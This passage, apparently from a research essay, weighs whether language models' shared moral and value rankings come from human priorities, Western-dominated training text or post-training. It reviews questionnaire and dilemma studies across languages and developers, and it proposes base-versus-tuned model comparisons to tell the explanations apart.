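However, models differ in their moral judgements. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam. Compared with a national sample of Americans, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. Models from the same developer tended to resemble one another. OpenAI's were especially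 lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average.

So there is a broad common ranking, with visible differences between developers.

### What a shared circle leaves open

Like the invented countries A and B, two models can share a value structure and still have different priorities, and in the extreme case every priority could be reversed. Suppose every person's centred ratings changed sign, so that someone who had rated benevolence 1.5 points above their own average and power 2 points below it now did the reverse. For any two values *x* and *y*,

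corr(−*x*, −*y*) = corr(*x*, *y*)

average of −*x* = −(average of *x*)

Reversing every value rating leaves the correlations between values unchanged, so the Schwartz circle stays the same, but it also reverses the priorities. Benevolence drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and power rises to the top. A universal circle is therefore just as compatible with models that rank power highest as with models that rank benevolence highest. Experiments with value-anchor prompts came close to demonstrating this, since one model could rate values along the same curve whether the prompt assigned it benevolence or power.

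The circle does explain something, though. If two models' ratings follow the cosine curve, with their favourite values at angles *φ*₁ and *φ*₂, then across evenly spaced values their profiles correlate at

*r* = cos(*φ*₁ − *φ*₂)

On the Schwartz circle, models with the same favourite value agree perfectly, models whose favourites are 40° apart correlate at .77, and models with opposite favourites correlate at −1. The circular structure therefore means that models that share a favourite also agree about the other values. But if the favourites were scattered evenly around the circle, the average correlation would be zero, so the circle can't explain why models share a favourite.

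The profile Han and colleagues found does not fit the curve well. Most models scored high on both security and self-direction, which are almost opposite each other on the circle. Tradition ranked near the bottom, although it lies between benevolence and security.

Moral foundations theory also doesn't explain which values a model prioritizes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the foundations should correspond to identifiable geometric structures inside models, because models learn from human language. Finding such structures would show that a model distinguishes care from loyalty, but not that it gives one priority over the other.

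The inheritance explanation also requires that humans share priorities as well as a structure, and that models inherited both. Schwartz and Bardi found a common human ranking of values, which supports the claim about humans, and the models' ranking resembles it fairly well. Benevolence and self-direction are near the top of both rankings, and power and tradition are near the bottom. However, the human top three includes universalism, while the models' top three has security instead.

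Once we assume a common human ranking of values, the shared structure adds almost nothing to the explanation. Models could inherit that ranking even if the values were related differently in every country. The explanation is then a claim about priorities, so the decades of research on the factor structure of moral foundations and Schwartz's circle of values no longer directly support it.

The revised claim also has a problem, because if models copied the average human's priorities, those that learn better should come closer to that average. Kirgis found that for almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. Zhang and colleagues likewise found advanced models at or beyond the edge of the human range. These findings don't refute inheritance, since capable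 models may differ in other ways too, such as how much their developers trained them after the initial learning from text. But they do mean that something else is pushing models away from the average.

### Agreement where the human structure is sturdiest

If every society organises a moral concern in the same way, models should learn the same thing about it from text in any language, but if societies organise it differently, what models learn should depend on the text. The shared-structure explanation therefore predicts that models will agree most, across languages and developers, on the foundations that are most consistent among people. They should agree least on purity, the only foundation for which Atari and colleagues judged that country averages could not be compared.

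Meltem Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* provides data for a rough test. She gave the MFQ-2 to four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo) 100 times in each of eight languages. Care had the highest average of the six foundations in 30 of the 32 model-language combinations, which looks like good support for the prediction.

But a foundation can rank first everywhere and still have an unstable score. The next table compares how consistent each foundation is among people with how stable it is in the models. Spread is the standard deviation of a model's eight language averages, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the spread after subtracting each model's average across the six foundations in a language from its scores in that language.

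| Foundation | Human intercepts that differed between countries | Spread across languages | Spread after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | .55 | .35 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | .59 | .22 |
| Authority | 16.7% | .45 | .19 |
| Equality | 21.9% | .44 | .36 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | .55 | .19 |
| Purity | 39.5% | .45 | .25 |

The prediction fails because the foundations that work most consistently among people were not the most stable in models. Purity was more stable than care on both measures. The prediction also fails in the comparison between developers. Averaged over the eight languages, the highest and lowest of the four models were .91 points apart on care and .64 on purity.

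This is a weak test, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and two of them are small. Some of the variation probably arises because the models read some languages poorly. Mistral NeMo, for example, averaged below 2.5 out of 5 on all six foundations in Arabic. The comparison also lacks a human control, which would show how much people's averages on each foundation vary across the same eight languages.

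These scores show one trace of a human pattern. People in WEIRD countries endorse purity least. Aksoy reports that the models' purity scores were generally higher in Western languages, but so were most of their other scores. After centring, all four models placed purity lower relative to the other foundations in English, French, Spanish and Russian (−.40 on average) than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese (−.21). Models may therefore learn some of the priorities of a language's speakers from its text, although Chinese is an exception, since all four models had relatively low purity scores in it.

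Results for newer models are similar. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, given in several languages, care scores were fairly high in most languages, while scores for the other foundations varied. Purity was unusually high in Hindi. The paper treats these scores only as a supplement, because prompts can easily change a model's answers to questionnaires, and its chart comes from an earlier set of languages.

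The researchers put more trust in the models' decisions. Across 264,897 decisions about translated dilemmas, they tested whether words associated with each foundation predicted that a model would call an action permissible. Care words predicted permission in four of the six languages and purity words predicted refusal in five, so purity was at least as consistent as care. On dilemmas that people had written and judged in each language, local respondents' concern for care did not predict the models' choices in any language, and their concern for purity did so only in Russian. Neither result fits the prediction.

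Schwartz's values don't support this explanation either. Across the 49 cultural groups, only the three self-enhancement values (achievement and the two kinds of power) didn't reach metric invariance. If models agreed more where the human structure is more robust, they should disagree about these values in particular. But most of the 44 models rank power and achievement low.

### Western text as a source of shared priorities

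People in Western societies wrote most of the text that models learn from. A model trained mostly on their writing can pick up their priorities directly, so this skew could determine which values the model ranks highest, whereas a universal structure could not. The skew would also affect every developer's models, since developers all draw on much the same internet text.

The largest study of this skew is *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. Two of the psychologists behind MFQ-2 worked on it, and the full results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each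 country would answer each MFQ-2 item, ten times per question. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Zewail and colleagues tested whether the use of English explained why the models underestimated non-Western moral concern. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated it. The same pattern appeared in scores for Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, based on data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

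These are estimates of other people's values, so they don't directly show what the models favour. Some of the error could also come from the surveys. If people in Morocco agree with statements more readily than Canadians do, their MFQ-2 scores will be inflated, and a model that doesn't reproduce this habit will seem to underestimate their values. The same habit could raise many of the cooperation scores. Centring each country's scores before the comparison would show how much of the gap remains.

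A habit of agreeing can't explain the whole pattern, because it pushes all six scores the same way. According to an earlier abstract of the study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the GPT models overestimated care and underestimated purity. Kirgis found the same tilt in the models' own judgments. A simple version of the Western explanation doesn't easily account for this tilt, because his baseline was already American. American text should produce American priorities, unless the people who write most of it are more secular and liberal than other Americans, which is quite possible.

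Models also exaggerate differences within Western societies. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as various kinds of people and compared the results with 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored men .58 points higher than women on tradition, while in the survey women scored .11 points higher. It scored left-wing people .74 points higher than right-wing people on hedonism, while the difference in the survey was .03. Errors this large about Europeans suggest that GPT-4o hasn't learned an accurate picture of human priorities.

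Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can move away from their usual profile. He had Llama (American), Mistral (French) and Qwen (Chinese) models answer MFQ-2 from the perspective of 19 countries, with 50 samples per country. He concluded that the models flatten moral diversity. Mistral 7B's answers for different countries were statistically indistinguishable on 34 of the 36 items. But the smaller Qwen model's answers differed between countries on all but two items, so flattening is not a general property of language models.

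In Münker's study, the models' answers fitted those of Japanese respondents worst. This may reflect how people use rating scales more than it reflects Japanese morality, because Japanese respondents gave unusually low answers to MFQ-2, and a model that gives middling or high answers to everything will be furthest from theirs.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those of each country's population on whether 13 kinds of act, from tax cheating to abortion, can ever be justified. The questions used the wording and languages of two large international surveys. The model's answers matched the population's best for English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries than the populations' answers did, while differences within each group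 were about the same or slightly larger.

Most of this compression came from personal and bioethical questions such as homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia, where the model's answers in every language clustered around the WEIRD range. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people in other countries. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do.

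Political violence showed the opposite pattern. People in nearly every country reject it, but the model's answers varied a lot between languages, and many fell near the middle of the scale. If models inherited whatever humans agree on, their answers on this topic should be among the firmest and most consistent.

### Training after the initial learning

After a model learns from text, developers put it through post-training before releasing it. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, where it learns which of two answers people prefer. Han and colleagues think the shared ranking among their 44 models probably comes from this stage, because developers train models to give ethical and socially desirable answers.

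A result from moral dilemmas supports them. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 Western and Chinese models on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The Reddit community found the writer at fault in 53.6% of cases, and the models did so in 39.6% on average. For 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection, the figures were 50% and 29.7%. Twelve of the 13 models were more lenient than people on the Reddit dilemmas, and all 13 were more lenient on the Chinese ones.

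The models' leniency can't come from copying either group's verdicts, because both groups were harsher. A more natural explanation is that developers on both sides of the Pacific train assistants to be agreeable, and the writer of each story is in the user's position. The human baselines are rough, though, because Reddit users are not a representative sample and Li and colleagues derived the Chinese figure by converting multiple-choice answers into guilty or not-guilty verdicts.

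Language affected the verdicts less than this shared bias did. Among the nine models that could reason in either language, switching the reasoning between English and Chinese changed the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the story changed it by 3.5. The models differed from the human verdicts by 14 points on one set and 20 on the other.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on a model's final values, which came to match those in the example answers and persisted through later stages. Preference optimisation with widely used data changed these values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those data express nearly the same values. When the researchers built preference data with a larger difference in values between the two answers, preference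 optimisation could override the values learned in fine-tuning.

This is close to the reversal argument carried out in practice. Models that had learned from the same text ended up with different priorities depending on what their developers did next, so whatever structure the text had given them did not determine what they favoured. It also suggests that models from different developers have similar values because the developers' example answers probably express similar values.

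The evidence that post-training also narrows the range of values a model expresses is more indirect. Farid and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Russo and colleagues, who found that models draw on a narrower range of moral values than people do. Zhang and colleagues saw unusually steady answers in about half of their representative models, which also suggests narrowing. Neither finding comes from comparing the same models before and after tuning, so the narrow range could already come from the text the models were first trained on.

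### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that change one source of values at a time. A base model is one that has learned from text but has had no post-training.

| Comparison | If models inherit common human priorities | If Western text dominates | If post-training dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models and their tuned versions | Base models from different developers already agree | Base models already agree, on a Western ranking | Agreement mostly appears after tuning |
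| Base models trained on text in different languages | Similar rankings in every language | Rankings vary with the society that wrote the text | Little agreement in any language |
| Values with sturdy and unstable human structures | Most agreement on care, least on purity | Low purity in every language | Agreement on whatever developers train for |

Aksoy's averages and the decisions studied by Farid and colleagues allow only the last comparison, and neither shows the pattern that inheritance predicts. Both studies tested models after post-training, however, so tuning could have hidden a pattern in the training text.

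Aksoy describes a 2024 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models questions from the World Values Survey. They found that both the mix of languages in the training text and the language of the prompt affected the answers. This is evidence against the idea that models pick up the same priorities from any human text.

Farid and colleagues searched the training data of one open model, OLMo-2, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched the training text verbatim. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer: 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. Yet when another model labeled the ethical theories in the explanations, utilitarian reasoning was the most common in five of the six languages, and duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning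 can emerge from quite different texts.

That conclusion would favour inheritance, but it rests on two different models. The labelled explanations came from Qwen 3.5, while the training data searched were OLMo-2's. A matching phrase also doesn't show that a page shaped the model's judgment. A multilingual model has one set of parameters for all its languages and usually goes through one round of post-training. These could produce similar reasoning in every language, whatever the texts said.

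The comparison between base and tuned models is the most practical of the three, because some developers publish both versions. *Value Drifts* shows that tuning can determine a model's values, but the comparison also requires testing whether base models from different developers agree before tuning. A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so it may respond to a questionnaire with more questionnaire items. Researchers can instead record the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, as Andersen and Dichas did with the Norwegian questionnaire. If base models from American, French and Chinese developers already rank benevolence well above power, post-training can't be the main source of the agreement. Repeating the test on base models trained mostly on Arabic or Hindi text would then help to show whether the ranking reflects shared human values or Western ones.
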